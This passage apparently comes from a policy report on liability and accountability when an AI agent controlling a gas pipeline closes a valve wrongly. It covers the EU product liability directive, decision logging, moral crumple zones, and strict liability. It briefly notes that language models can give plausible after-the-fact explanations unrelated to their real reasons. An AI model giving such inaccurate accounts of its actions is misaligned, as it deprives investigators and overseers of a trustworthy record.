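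Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective if the company refuses. They can also presume this if the product didn't meet mandatory safety rules designed to prevent the harm, which may include the AI Act's rules once they apply. A supplier could therefore lose a case it would have won if its agent had kept usable logs. A contract can divide the compensation between the supplier and the pipeline company, but it can't reduce what either owes an injured person under the directive.

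Member states' deadline for writing the directive into national law is also December 9, 2026. If a country is late, an injured person there can't rely on the directive directly against a private supplier. The country's courts would have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, so the same faulty update could have different legal consequences on either side of a border.

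### Reconstructing the decision

All of these claims and defenses will be hard to prove without a record of what the agent did. The SCADA log would show when a valve closed but not why, so investigators of the January closure would need several kinds of evidence.

| Record | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| The readings the agent received, with their times | Whether the pressure looked like a rupture |
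| The model version, instructions and saved memory | Whether the update changed the decision |
| Documents retrieved, tools called and their results | Whether a shift note or a simulator misled the agent |
| The limits and permissions in force | Whether the agent was allowed to close the valve |
| Commands sent, commands blocked and the valve's response | What the agent ordered and what the equipment did |
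| Messages on the screen, overrides and other staff responses | Whether the employee had a real chance to object |
| A separate identity for the agent | Whether software or a person sent the command |

Zhang, Sun and colleagues propose saving a snapshot of the inputs, the retrieved documents, the model version and the random seed (the number that starts the model's random choices). They point out that power grids already have recorders that capture the order of events during a fault, but agents have no equivalent. Even with the same seed, a language model may give a different answer on different hardware, and a supplier may retire the old version. The company should therefore save the agent's actual output as well as what it needs to run the agent again. It should also treat any explanation the agent writes afterward as a clue to check, because language models can give plausible reasons that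 had little to do with their answers.

The separate identity, which the nine-agency guidance also recommends, matters for the employee because if an agent sends its commands through the login of whoever is on duty, the log will show that this person closed the valve. CruxOCM's start-up software, for example, enters commands on a person's behalf. Anyone reading the log needs to be able to tell the software's commands from the person's.

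Companies should keep a detailed record, since the storage it needs is manageable. A network with 300,000 data points, saved every 15 seconds at 16 bytes each, produces about 28 gigabytes a day, or 10 terabytes a year. The company should keep the record where neither the agent nor its supplier can alter it. Six months is too short a time to keep records of serious events, because the US government generally has five years to seek a civil penalty, and the EU directive allows most product claims for up to ten years after the sale.

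### The employee on duty

That employee could become what Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher who studies how people work with automation, calls a moral crumple zone. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the person nearest an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. That person takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island accident and Air France Flight 447, in which public accounts focused on the operators' mistakes and gave less attention to how the automation had shaped them.

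A later case fits the idea well. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. They said the safety driver had been watching a show on a phone, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The driver had been inattentive, but Uber had given one person the dull job of watching a car that usually drove itself, and had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during testing.

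The pipeline cases fit Elish's warning less well. After San Bruno and the Merrimack Valley, the companies took the criminal blame, and at Bellingham an executive got a heavier sentence than the control room operator. The warning is still useful because operators can also be dismissed or faulted in a report. An internal account of the January closure could easily contain the line "the operator failed to object", which is true but omits nearly everything that mattered. Such cases may become more common, since Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to give people fewer opportunities to intervene in real time.

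Some people would say that a named human must always be responsible. Naming someone helps because, when a designer, a supplier, a pipeline company and a control room have all contributed to a decision, each can blame the others. A person who knows they will have to answer for an agent is also more likely to insist on testing it. But if the company names whoever happens to be on shift, the rule can create a crumple zone, where that person takes the blame for a decision they had little control over.

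The company should name someone who had the time, information and authority to make a different choice. In the January case, that is the manager who approved the 40-second window and allowed remote updates, after having months to consider both. Sharma and Pursiainen describe a similar role, the "human-in-command", who sets the goals and safety limits within which the AI operates. Even this person's approval can become a formality. A manager who must sign 500 sets of safety limits a year, with no staff to check them, has little more control than the employee with 40 seconds.

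Strict liability would make the pipeline company pay for the harm whether or not anyone was careless. Injured people would not have to work out which line of code or employee was at fault, and the company could then try to recover money from the supplier. Strict liability would also give the company a reason to prevent mistakes. Suppose testing every update costs $200,000 a year and lowers the annual chance of a $20 million closure from 2 percent to 0.5 percent. The testing saves an average of $300,000 a year, so a company that bears the whole loss should pay for it. If the company's terms of service limit its liability to $2 million, its saving falls to $30,000 and testing costs more than it saves. For a supplier whose contract caps its liability at $500,000, the saving is only $7,500.

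Germany already makes owners of gas and electricity lines strictly liable for some harm, but only harm caused by the gas or electricity itself, such as an explosion. A new rule would have to explicitly cover harm from wrongful closures, such as a town losing heat because its gas was cut off.

A rule that applied only to AI would also give the company a reason to rely on people to close emergency valves, if it had to pay for every wrong closure by an agent but only for careless delays by its staff. At San Bruno, people took 95 minutes to close the valves. Liability should therefore be the same whether a person or an agent closes the valve or fails to close it.

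Strict liability and a named manager can work together, because compensation and blame serve different purposes. The company would pay the resident's family and the cold households without a long argument about fault. The manager would have to explain why the agent had that authority, and prosecutors would still have to prove that someone knew of the danger and disregarded it. The employee could deserve blame in a different case, for example if they had watched a clear and mistaken countdown for ten minutes, with nothing else to do, and not pressed a working stop button.
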